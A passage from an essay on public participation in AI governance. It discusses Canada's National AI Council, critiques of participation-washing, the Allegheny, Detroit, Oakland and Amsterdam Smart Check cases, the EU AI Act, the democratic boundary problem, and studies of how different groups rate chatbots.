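Green and Véliz could both be right, since a company can listen sincerely and still do what is profitable. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah (2026) made a similar point at the Vatican in May, at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, when he said it was enormously important to have critics who don't share the labs' incentives. He also said that some of the questions AI raises are not ones "a lab can answer".

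Guests at a private meeting are not in the best position to be such critics. The company chooses whom to invite, and Green's invitation came through a friend of a friend. Outsiders can't compare what the guests recommended with what the company did unless someone publishes the recommendations. In a published review of the constitution, Rabbi Mois Navon draws on Jewish thought to propose specific revisions. He also argues that it would be more prudent to treat Claude as psychologically sensitive but not sentient, whereas the constitution leaves open whether Claude is sentient. Because his review is public, anyone can check whether Anthropic accepted his advice in the next version.

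### Who gets a seat in Canada

When a government appoints the experts, the public can at least see who they are and dispute the choices. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026 to advise on the country's AI strategy, including faster adoption, support for "national champions", safety and the protection of democracy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names 13 members, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the EU code's working groups, and Sanja Fidler, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) also lists a venture capitalist, a McKinsey adviser, a former banker and a former national security adviser.

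That month, civil-society groups, academics and community leaders objected to the selection in an open letter, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The organisers had sorted the members by sector and found many from government, universities, finance and technology, but nobody who was clearly there to represent civil society. The announcement also did not mention dedicated seats for Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people.

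The letter's signatories argue, in part, that the council lacks expertise in the history of social policy, technology's effects on mental health, AI's environmental impact, and how inequality becomes part of institutions. They agree with the government's statement that AI required "an increasingly wide range of expertise and experience", but want that range to include the experience of people who live with AI systems. Carney could meet much of this objection by appointing a psychologist, an environmental scientist and a historian of the welfare state.

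That wouldn't satisfy the letter's other demand, for representation. AI by All argues that governing AI involves choices about values and rights, and that communities should take part in those choices before the government has made the main decisions. A psychologist on the council could explain how chatbots affect teenagers but would have no mandate to speak for them. For First Nations, Inuit and Métis peoples, the letter asks for a separate nation-to-nation process, designed with their governments and organisations. This claim is stronger than a request for seats because it rests on constitutional rights and self-government.

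It isn't obvious how to fill the other seats. The letter lists nine overlapping kinds of group, from labour and disability communities to independent media, and one seat for each would expand the council from 13 members to 22. Someone would still have to choose which organisation represents young people, for instance. A union with elected leaders has a better claim to represent workers than a small charity has to represent everyone it hopes to help.

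Canada's previous experience suggests that a few seats for civil society and communities wouldn't end the argument over representation. In September 2025, the government set up a task force to help shape its AI strategy during a 30-day national consultation. *AI Strategy Task Force*, a page from the federal innovation department (ISED), describes the members as coming from industry, academia and civil society. They included representatives of a large public-sector union and the First Nations Technology Council. Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that critics still called the task force "industry-dominated" and that advocates asked for a separate council for civil society and communities. In June 2026, the Canadian Human Rights Commission also urged the government to engage diverse communities (So, 2026, *Canadian Human Rights Commission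 urges government to engage diverse communities*).

ISED says the new National Council complements existing advisory bodies, and BNN Bloomberg counts it as at least the fourth on AI, after groups on labour and culture. The government named the culture council's members on 19 November (Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council*, 2026). *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the culture council has 14 seats. Specialised councils can examine a subject more closely than a general one, but the National Council advises on issues that cut across departments. People who sit only on the labour or culture council could therefore miss the discussions in which the government weighs jobs or artists' rights against faster adoption.

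None of these seats gives its holder the power to decide policy. Ministers remain accountable for it, and the prime minister's office says that Carney will "play an active role" in setting the National Council's agenda. A union representative could tell the council how scheduling software affects warehouse workers only if the subject came up.

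## The charge that participation leaves power where it was

Canada's National Council can advise ministers on AI but can't make them act, and critics think most participation in AI has the same limit. Birhane and colleagues recall a similar complaint on a French poster from May 1968, which conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit". They think AI researchers are starting to repeat a cycle in which people embrace participation as a remedy and then lose faith in it because the powerful stay powerful.

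### What the critics object to

Participation-washing means claiming to have included people without giving them influence over the decision. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) warns against it and describes several ways participation can exploit the people who take part.

One form of participation is unpaid labour. People who solve a reCAPTCHA picture puzzle to get into a website are also labelling images, and drivers who use Google Maps supply the data for its traffic predictions. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask these people for consent, let them opt out and pay them if they agree. Payment would make the arrangement fairer, but it would not give them a say over what the company builds.

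Participation can also be just for show. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them can do so without using anything residents say. In an article for Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, Bondre adds that participatory AI projects often attract educated, tech-savvy people and then claim to represent the whole community.

The most serious complaint is that participation can manufacture consent. Sloane and colleagues point to international development, where agencies used local participation to overcome resistance to their schemes. A company that has already made the main decisions could similarly cite attendance at its workshops as approval, and participants might then have been better off not attending.

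Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that even sincere developers hold arbitrary power over everyone else as long as they choose whom to invite to take part and which suggestions to use. They compare such a developer to a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well but can stop at any time. On this view, it doesn't matter much that OpenAI adopted some of the public's changes to its Model Spec, because its staff were free to refuse them all.

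Most of these complaints may only show that institutions do participation badly. A city could pay people, hold the workshop earlier and recruit more widely. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* makes the stronger charge that AI audits and assessments turn criticism into "non-threatening reports" and that the whole system is built to neutralise scrutiny. If that is right, better workshops won't help, and people need power that the institution can't take away.

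The two claims also lead to different predictions. If the problem is poor practice, a well-run process should sometimes stop a system or change its purpose, even when the organisers have the final say. If institutions can't do participation well, this should almost never happen.

### How much influence participants have had

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analyses 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and draws on interviews with 12 of the researchers who wrote them. It examines why each project involved people, what they could influence, who took part and in what form, and places the answers on a scale with four modes of participation. Participants who are consulted state their preferences, and those who are included discuss options that someone else has set. Those who collaborate help create the options, and those who own the process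 decide how it runs and what comes out of it.

Most of the projects were consultative:

| Question | Number of projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To improve the user experience: 80. To shape the system's scope and purpose: 8 |
| What could they influence? | The user interface: 80. The model, including its features or cut-offs: 8. Whether to use AI at all: 0 |
| Who took part? | People the project leaders had chosen: 74. Community members who stayed involved throughout: 3 |
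| What form did it take? | Eliciting preferences or values, for example through surveys and interviews: 68. Meeting the same participants more than once: 18 |

Many of the researchers had wanted to do more but had run out of time or money, or had managers with other priorities. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing.

Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system, so their review would probably have missed a community that had persuaded researchers to abandon AI. The zero in the table therefore can't show how often communities stop a system. The review is still strong evidence that researchers who build AI with participants usually just consult them.

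*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a public repository with 131 records of participatory AI projects, shows an almost opposite picture. Of these projects, 39 are community-led, 26 use co-design, 22 involve participants in governance, and only six are public consultations. Participants most often helped define the problem (85 projects) and rarely helped develop the model (9).

The difference comes largely from the entry requirements. Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes any project that merely asked people for their opinions. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and warns that the figures describe the collection, not the whole field. The repository is a good source of examples of participation that goes beyond consultation, but it can't show how common they are. A documented way to influence decisions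 also doesn't prove that anyone used it successfully.

Companies appear to do less than either group of projects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) is based on interviews with nine practitioners who worked on public participation in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The labs used participation only occasionally and had no consistent standards for it. Practitioners described high costs, managers with other incentives, isolation from the teams that built products, and commercial secrecy.

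Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They also reviewed guidance from 29 organisations outside the private sector, 26 of which gave rebalancing power over decisions as one reason to involve stakeholders. Only 11% of the practitioners said giving affected people agency was one of their reasons for involving stakeholders.

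About 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who don't use the system, 32% reported an effect and 11% had involved them. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what a system was for. One, who had warned of serious risks to a vulnerable group, recalled management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

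Neither study can give a reliable rate for the industry. Nine interviews are too few, and 99 of the 130 survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may not resemble staff at the largest AI companies. But the interviewees in both studies probably cared more about participation than their colleagues did, so the interviews are unlikely to understate what companies do.

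### Where demands to refuse a system disappear

None of these studies follows a particular demand to see what an institution did with it. In October 2026, Pandey and Saxena tried to do this with 22 documents about three American cases. They argue that public agencies fall into a "legibility trap", which has three parts:

1. An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded.
2. It decides what kinds of input to record before anyone speaks, through its contracts, review templates and report formats.
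3. The demands that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to deploy the system, don't fit any of those categories.

Suppose a county hands out a feedback form with boxes for accuracy, privacy and ease of use. A mother who thinks the county shouldn't score families at all might write her objection under "privacy". The county then reports a privacy concern, tightens its data security and says it has responded. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Pandey and Saxena take the idea from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the people they govern in order to administer them.

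Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, fits this description best. In August 2016, it began using a model to score families for risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county said in a public FAQ that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. But the stakeholders in its process evaluation were caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that included the scored families as participants.

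When the meetings turned to whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. Other researchers had found that affected families objected to a more basic feature, the use of poverty as a sign of risk to children. The official documents don't mention this objection, even as something the county considered and rejected. An outside ethics review concentrated on whether the county should use the most accurate tool available, which assumes that the county should be scoring families at all.

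Detroit police contracted for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council, and added it to a camera network called Project Green Light. Opponents addressed the council in September 2020, when it considered extending the contract. The activist Tawana Petty told councillors that the city was using the technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate said that victims of crime "want any and all tools" that might bring justice, and the council voted for the extension.

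Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another. In 2021, after more campaigning, Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, but the police can skip both steps in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. Petty described being "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. Pandey and Saxena count this exhaustion as a separate harm, because people who keep speaking and never get a proper answer can lose the ability to take part in politics.

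Oakland did better. Residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a later ordinance, the city council must consider the commission's advice and decide that a technology's benefits outweigh its costs before the city can acquire it. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial escape to four conditions:

- The power to say no was in law before any particular proposal came up.
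- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents didn't have to prove it harmful.
- Oversight continued every year after approval.

The arrangement still had serious weaknesses. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give it documents it had requested. The commission also only advises, while the elected council holds the power to refuse, so residents gained a guaranteed form of what Arnstein calls consultation.

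The comparison with Detroit is less clear than Pandey and Saxena suggest. Detroit's council must also vote under the 2021 ordinance, and their introduction mentions an emergency exception in Oakland's law too. The independent commission and the annual reports may therefore explain more of the difference than the council's power to refuse.

Detroit also fits the theory less well than Allegheny does. Pandey and Saxena's evidence for the 2020 hearing is a report by the public radio station WDET, which quotes Petty's statement. The councillors heard a demand to stop using the system and rejected that demand in a vote, so better records wouldn't have given Petty a majority, though they would help the families in Allegheny.

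The study also has more general limits. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for their differences, and all three are American and involved organised opponents. They settled disagreements about how to interpret the documents through discussion and gave no statistics on how often they agreed. Documents can also show what an agency wrote without showing why officials made a decision.

Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single well-designed process that gave a community real accountability over a deployed public AI system without outside legal authority. They found no such case. Amsterdam may be one, because welfare recipients there told the city to abandon an algorithm and it eventually did.

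### The welfare algorithm that Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. In late 2021, they presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. "Everyone was against it," one member recalls in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

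In March 2022, the Participation Council told the city to stop. According to the project's page on Openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and they objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also called the data processing disproportionate. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so nearly all the applicants whose data the city fed into the model would be honest.

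The city responded to the complaint about age by removing age from the model and reducing the number of variables. No change to the model could answer the complaint about proportion, which would apply even if the model were perfectly accurate, and the city went ahead anyway. Pandey and Saxena would expect officials to act on the objections that fitted their project and pass over the one that didn't. But the city didn't filter the demand to stop out of its records, since it reported the demand in its own account of the project.

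The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers gave some of the training data more weight and some less, which appeared to solve the problem. The city said in *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model judged applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot that began in spring 2023.

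Accounts of the pilot disagree. The Pulitzer Center article reports that Smart Check flagged more people than before, was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny, and was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city says the model appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives, but that the test for bias was inconclusive.

The journalists' account has the advantage of an outside check. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the reporters sent officials code to run on it and received the combined results. Both accounts agree on the most important point, that the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

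Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The pilot was therefore the immediate cause of his decision. The recipients had objected 20 months earlier without stopping the project, and its manager wanted another year to improve the model.

The city faced other pressures besides the pilot. Earlier that November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, had recommended ending the project. Groot Wassink later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The recipients may have made such criticism more likely, but there is no direct evidence of this.

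According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing the algorithm. That is fair for the choice of variables but not for the decision to stop. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued with a system that recipients had told it to abandon. Amsterdam is therefore not the counterexample Pandey and Saxena were looking for. The Participation Council has not existed since 2024.

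Recipients also had little chance to change which problem the city worked on. Advocates wanted it to address benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living, and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

### Giving participants power of their own

A right to refuse would have let the Participation Council end Smart Check in March 2022, saving part of the roughly €535,000 that the city estimates it spent. A right to appeal is a poor substitute, because it helps only one person, and only after the system has made a mistake. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic opposition to it.

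But refusing a new system means keeping the old one. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A committee of 15 would also decide for about 35,000 recipients, some of whom might prefer an algorithm to a suspicious caseworker. One compromise would be to let the committee block a system unless the elected council overrode it in a public vote and gave written reasons.

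A binding vote protects the people at risk only if they can win it. The council's vote in Detroit was binding, and Petty's side lost. A vote among welfare recipients would protect them better but would give no say to the taxpayers who fund the benefits. In Oakland, an independent body reviews the proposal first and elected politicians then have to defend their decision, which is a reasonable compromise.

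Independent organisations also need money. The graphic workers in UTOPIA had a union to support them, but few welfare claimants do. Pandey and Saxena want governments to fund independent community review and community organisations to secure rights to see an agency's records. A city could stop funding its critics, and community councils with control over data would face the same risk. An ordinance that set aside a fixed share of every AI contract for outside review would be harder to reverse than an annual grant.

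Maas and Moreno Inglés would add a legal duty to involve people. They would require every design process to include an independent person or body trained in stakeholder inclusion. This party would suggest whom to invite and check that developers took the input into account. They don't think a law should list the groups that developers must consult, because even two hospitals in the same country may work differently. Developers would also have to disclose what people told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

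Companies would probably take such a duty seriously. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, practitioners who involved stakeholders partly to meet legal requirements ranked compliance, on average, as their second most important reason. But Pandey and Saxena warn that a duty to document participation favours whatever is easiest to document. They recommend requiring agencies to publish dissent, including demands not to deploy a system. That would deal with the problem in Allegheny, though an agency could still publish a demand and ignore it.

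Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt that legal duties would be enough while a few companies own most of the computing power behind AI. They want to explore other forms of ownership, including cooperatives run by workers and users. Changing ownership would address the imbalance more directly than any workshop, but they admit that nobody has yet set out a clear way to do it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

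The EU's AI Act mostly encourages participation without requiring it. Its recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties on their own, say that providers of high-risk systems should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing how to manage risks, and that organisations assessing a system's impact "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate. Maas and Moreno Inglés object that this lets companies and agencies decide whether to use participation, which is supposed to check their power.

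Kallina and colleagues present a passage on promoting "stakeholders' participation" as one of the Act's general requirements, but the passage comes from a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct for companies.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, does require public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. A model like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk because it affects people's access to benefits. Amsterdam would then have to write an assessment, but it could do so without consulting any welfare recipients. The city had already carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check, so this duty alone would have changed little.

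### How to tell whether participation changed a decision

The number of meetings held doesn't show whether participants influenced any decisions. Mushkani asks for records of when people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. Young argues that participation also needs a clear target, such as a particular model, standard or deployment that public input could change.

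Even a complete record doesn't show that the outcome would have been different without the participants. Showing that also requires knowing what the institution planned before the consultation. There is fairly good evidence that participants changed Smart Check's use of age, because the city had planned to use it and took it out after the Participation Council objected. The 
evidence is not sufficient for the decision to end the project, because the pilot came between the objection and the decision.

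The evidence that participants had influence is stronger when an institution gives up something it wanted. If a company accepts 40 suggestions that match its existing plans and rejects two that would cost it money, it can report a 95% acceptance rate, but the two rejections are better evidence of how much influence participants had.

Researchers could also compare places that have surveillance laws with places that don't. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed laws similar to Oakland's. Suppose police in those places had been buying ten surveillance systems a year, and under the new laws they propose six, all of which their councils approve. If purchases in similar cities without such a law fell only from ten to nine, the laws probably prevented about three purchases a year, because police dropped proposals they didn't expect to win. The 100% approval rate would hide this effect and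 make the councils look like a rubber stamp. Researchers would also need to check that police hadn't bought the missing three systems under an emergency exception.

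## Deciding which community's values apply

Critics who want participants to hold binding power also have to say who should participate. If Amsterdam had held a vote on Smart Check, the result could have depended on whether the voters were members of the Participation Council, all the city's welfare recipients or every resident.

A further vote can't settle which community's values apply, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) explains that if a second democratic body chooses the voters, someone must also choose that body's members, and so on without end. The problem rarely comes up within a country, because the state already has a list of citizens. An AI company has no such list, and more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month, according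 to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026).

### From everyone affected to everyone

The all-affected principle holds that people should have a say in any decision that affects their interests. It explains why it was wrong to deny women the vote, and why a country that plans a nuclear power station on its border should listen to the people on the other side. It also supports the claim that welfare recipients should have a say in decisions about a welfare fraud detector.

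However, the principle is hard to limit to one community. Suppose a company asks Kenyans whether its chatbot should discuss abortion in Kenya. The company could have asked about changing the rule everywhere, which would have affected far more people, but those people had no say over which question it asked. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that the principle is coherent only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. Otherwise, someone would need to know the decision before choosing the people who make it. For almost any subject, this group is nearly everyone in the world, so Goodin's ideal is a single global electorate.

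Goodin accepts that this may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited. But he thinks that including people with nothing at stake would do no harm, because they would vote at random and their votes would make no difference.

Votes from people with no stake in a decision cancel out only on average. Suppose 100 people have a stake in a decision and favour it by 60 to 40. If 10,000 others vote by tossing a coin, their votes will typically favour one side by about 100, far more than the original margin of 20. The minority of 40 would get their way about 42% of the time. Real voters also have opinions about things that don't affect them, so their votes might not cancel out even on average.

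### Counting stakes, or counting those who must obey

One reply to Goodin is to let everyone vote but give more weight to the votes of people with more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, two early advocates of this idea, argue that equal votes are fair when stakes are roughly equal, as they are in a general election. They don't count strong feelings alone as a stake.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a version of the principle in which a person's voting weight on each decision depends only on how much that decision affects them. In an AI version of their main example, three people share a chatbot, and each wants one change that matters enormously to them and slightly annoys the other two. With equal votes, every change loses by two to one. If the person most affected by each change has five votes and the others have one each, all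 three changes pass by five to two.

Weighting votes by stake is difficult because the stakes are hard to measure. In a city of a million people where 10,000 claim a benefit, the claimants would hold about 34% of the votes if each had 50 times as much at stake as another resident, and 60% if each had 150 times as much. Nobody can measure stakes precisely enough to settle whether the right figure is 50 or 150, so whoever sets the weights could decide the result.

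A company might also claim an enormous stake because it has invested so much. Angell and Huseby reply that a large investment isn't necessarily a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They discuss a rival proposal that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. That would limit the influence of the rich, but a poor family facing separate algorithms for benefits, housing and child protection would have to split its votes among all three, leaving fewer for each.

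Miller prefers to start from subjection, having to obey a rule that shapes one's life. Decision-makers must consider the interests of people affected in other ways, and sometimes consult them, but usually need not give them a vote. Job applicants, for instance, have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee.

On this view, welfare claimants have a stronger case for having a say than most chatbot users, who can ignore an answer. But Miller admits that subjection can be too narrow a test. A residents' association that plants trees doesn't coerce anyone, yet the neighbours should surely be able to take part in the decision.

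Miller's more useful suggestion is to consider changing a decision's domain (the places and people it applies to) or its scope (the issues it covers), as well as who votes on it. When a rule affects people who had no say in it, they could be given a vote, or the rule could apply to fewer people or cover fewer issues. For example, an AI company might avoid a global vote on religious advice by leaving that advice to local groups.

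### What changes when different people choose

This dispute would matter less if different groups wanted similar things from AI. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants described their values and then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, including some that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale.

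The ranking of the models depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the researchers counted only participants in the United States. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and one from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since the researchers found that even random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which model was best. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Anthropic's Claude 2 did better when the topic was open than when it was controversial, while Zephyr, a small open model, did the reverse.

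Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving one group the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the group, picked the model those people rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. When only men chose, the rest of the US sample tended to get a model they liked less. When only white people chose, the average rating across the whole population was higher than when a representative group chose, but non-white people were worse off, which a company looking only at the average would have missed.

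No model was the favourite of a majority. In the US sample, the best one had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer, compared with 25% for a random pick. But participants compared whole models rather than values, and length, formatting and refusals explained some of the differences. The participants were also English-speaking online workers, and the models they rated are now obsolete.

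A larger study from Meta separated values from the other differences between models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between an ordinary chatbot answer and three answers selected by the researchers, two expressing opposing values and one balanced. Most requests involved one of two contrasts, traditional versus secular values or security versus self-expression, which explain much of the variation in a worldwide survey of values.

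People within each country differed widely, but the 21 models did not. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants had scores in the range the models covered. The main analysis left out every case in which someone had picked the ordinary chatbot answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models. Some models also gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so a bilingual user may already get answers that reflect different values in each language.

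The narrow range of answers also limits what companies can learn from ratings, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. When a model produced four answers to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. When the researchers told a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

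### Who turns up

Large surveys can recruit through a polling company. Most participatory projects are smaller, and whoever does the recruiting often settles the boundary problem without meaning to. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects found their participants and interviewed five researchers about what had worked. Many projects fall into several of these categories:

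| Question | Number of projects out of 37 |
|---|---|
| How did they find people? | Through organisations: 22. Through advertising, websites and social media: 17. Through personal networks: 10. At events: 6 |
| Who started the recruitment? | Researchers: 24. Participants: 5 |
| Who took part? | People who would use the system's output: 24. People who supplied or labelled data: 23. People the system would make decisions about: 14 |
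| Did they document how they recruited every group? | Yes: 17. No: 20 |

Under Miller's test, the people a system makes decisions about have the best claim, but they were missing from 23 projects. Some of those projects involved no decisions about people, since the collection includes systems for identifying birds and other wildlife. But one project on a tool for hospital staff left out patients, partly because they were hard to involve. One interviewee had excluded a group because getting the necessary approvals could have added years to the study, but regretted it and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

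Cold calls had mixed results. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a successful collaboration. Another interviewee said an unexpected offer of payment could look like "weird marketing research", but kept making cold calls because personal contacts tended to have the same interests. It helped to offer pay, show examples of earlier work and explain what the group could contribute.

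Long partnerships with organisations that already had a community's trust worked better. Some researchers built these by holding regular events for local groups, until the groups began to approach them with problems of their own. But the partner organisation then influences whom the researchers meet. Kim and colleagues interviewed only researchers, most of them academics, so community groups might have a different view of which partnerships worked. Three of the five interviewees said their partners were no longer using the algorithms they had built together.

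### One model, many communities

A company can't spend years building a partnership with every community that uses a popular chatbot. Even if it could, it would end up with thousands of sets of local advice for a single model. Companies have therefore looked for methods that work with many people at once.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which began in 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to design participatory methods for AI governance. Each trial had to include at least 500 people, and OpenAI preferred online processes, though it recognised that they might lose some benefits of meeting in person. Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed the teams' reports and heard from members of six teams. They found that most projects were variations on Polis that used representative samples.

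Moats and Ganguly think this design rests on assumptions that few of the teams questioned: that participation has to scale, that it concerns one general model, that one procedure suits everyone, and that it should produce abstract principles that a representative public agrees on. They would rather start with a particular community and a task it cares about.

Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that those artists could be paid. Case Law for AI asked people to judge specific situations, such as a guest who refuses to leave an apartment, and varied details such as which state the apartment was in. Inclusive AI recruited disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South. It used a chatbot as moderator, which raises the question of how to include people who distrust chatbots.

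Moats and Ganguly also ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who asked ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected the teachers to object to Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind. One was more worried that students would learn to predict the questions if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes across the country. An online vote on principles for AI probably wouldn't have revealed this concern.

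The example supports using small exercises to find problems, but also shows their limits. One group of teachers noticed the risk of predictable quizzes, but they couldn't remove it on their own, because it comes from schools everywhere using the same model. Members of the Ubuntu-AI team propose a "fractal" arrangement, in which local discussions feed into more central ones. That would carry the teachers' warning to people who could act on it, but it would also bring back the boundary problem, since someone has to decide what to do when local groups disagree.

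### Testing the remedies on a shared hospital

Several remedies would let communities set their own rules, and an invented case shows how each works when one community's rule affects another. Town A has 60,000 voters and the region's only hospital, which uses AI to help rank emergency patients. Town A's residents pay a local tax towards the hospital and want the system to rank them ahead of equally ill patients from town B, which has 20,000 voters.

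The simplest remedy is to give one model several default settings. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a grieving user, who might want religious comfort or a secular reply. Suppose 70 of 100 people in one country and 30 of 100 in another want the religious reply, and the rest want the secular one. A single default for both countries would suit 100 of the 200 people, separate national defaults would suit 140, and letting users choose would suit all 200. National defaults solve only part of the problem because people within a country differ so much.

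Personal choice works well for grief because the answer affects hardly anyone else, but it doesn't help in the hospital, where one patient's place in the queue depends on another's. A separate setting for Town B would be useless because the town has no hospital to apply it to.

Community-specific models let a group write its own rules. In CIP's *Community Models*, members propose and vote on principles in Polis, and the principles selected by group-aware consensus form a constitution. Without retraining, the model compares each question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

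Three of the groups that tried it were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences. The former prisoners explained something an outside panel would probably have missed, which is that standard advice could put them at risk because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents. Their constitution therefore required the model always to put legal counsel ahead of contacting a parole officer.

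All three groups finished their constitutions, but many members hardly used the resulting chatbots. CIP found that people could usually get what they wanted by giving an ordinary chatbot better instructions, and that they found it easier to agree that a chatbot should be "respectful" than to say where existing models fell short. It concluded that collective rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's AI tutors, a court's legal tools or a hospital's triage system.

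Those are also the systems in which one group's rules are most likely to affect outsiders. The former prisoners' rule mainly affects the person asking for advice, but if the influencers' constitution allowed too much misinformation, their followers would be harmed without having had a vote. Similarly, if town A wrote the constitution for its hospital, group-aware consensus would protect minorities within A but not patients from B.

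A common floor would deal with this directly. Communities would write their own rules, but they would all have to follow a short list of shared ones, such as a ban on ranking patients by address. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, favour a similar approach, in which AI remains safe and cooperative, communities can customise it, and oversight has many legitimate centres instead of one.

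Someone still has to write the minimum rules that apply to every community. OpenAI already lets developers and users direct its models within limits that the company sets. A wider public could more easily agree on a short list of rules than on a whole constitution, because the list covers fewer issues. The hardest disputes would then be over what belongs on it. One community may see a rule against discussing same-sex relationships as a local custom, while another sees access to information about them as a protection every gay teenager should have. Disagreement within the first community makes it even harder to leave the matter to local choice.

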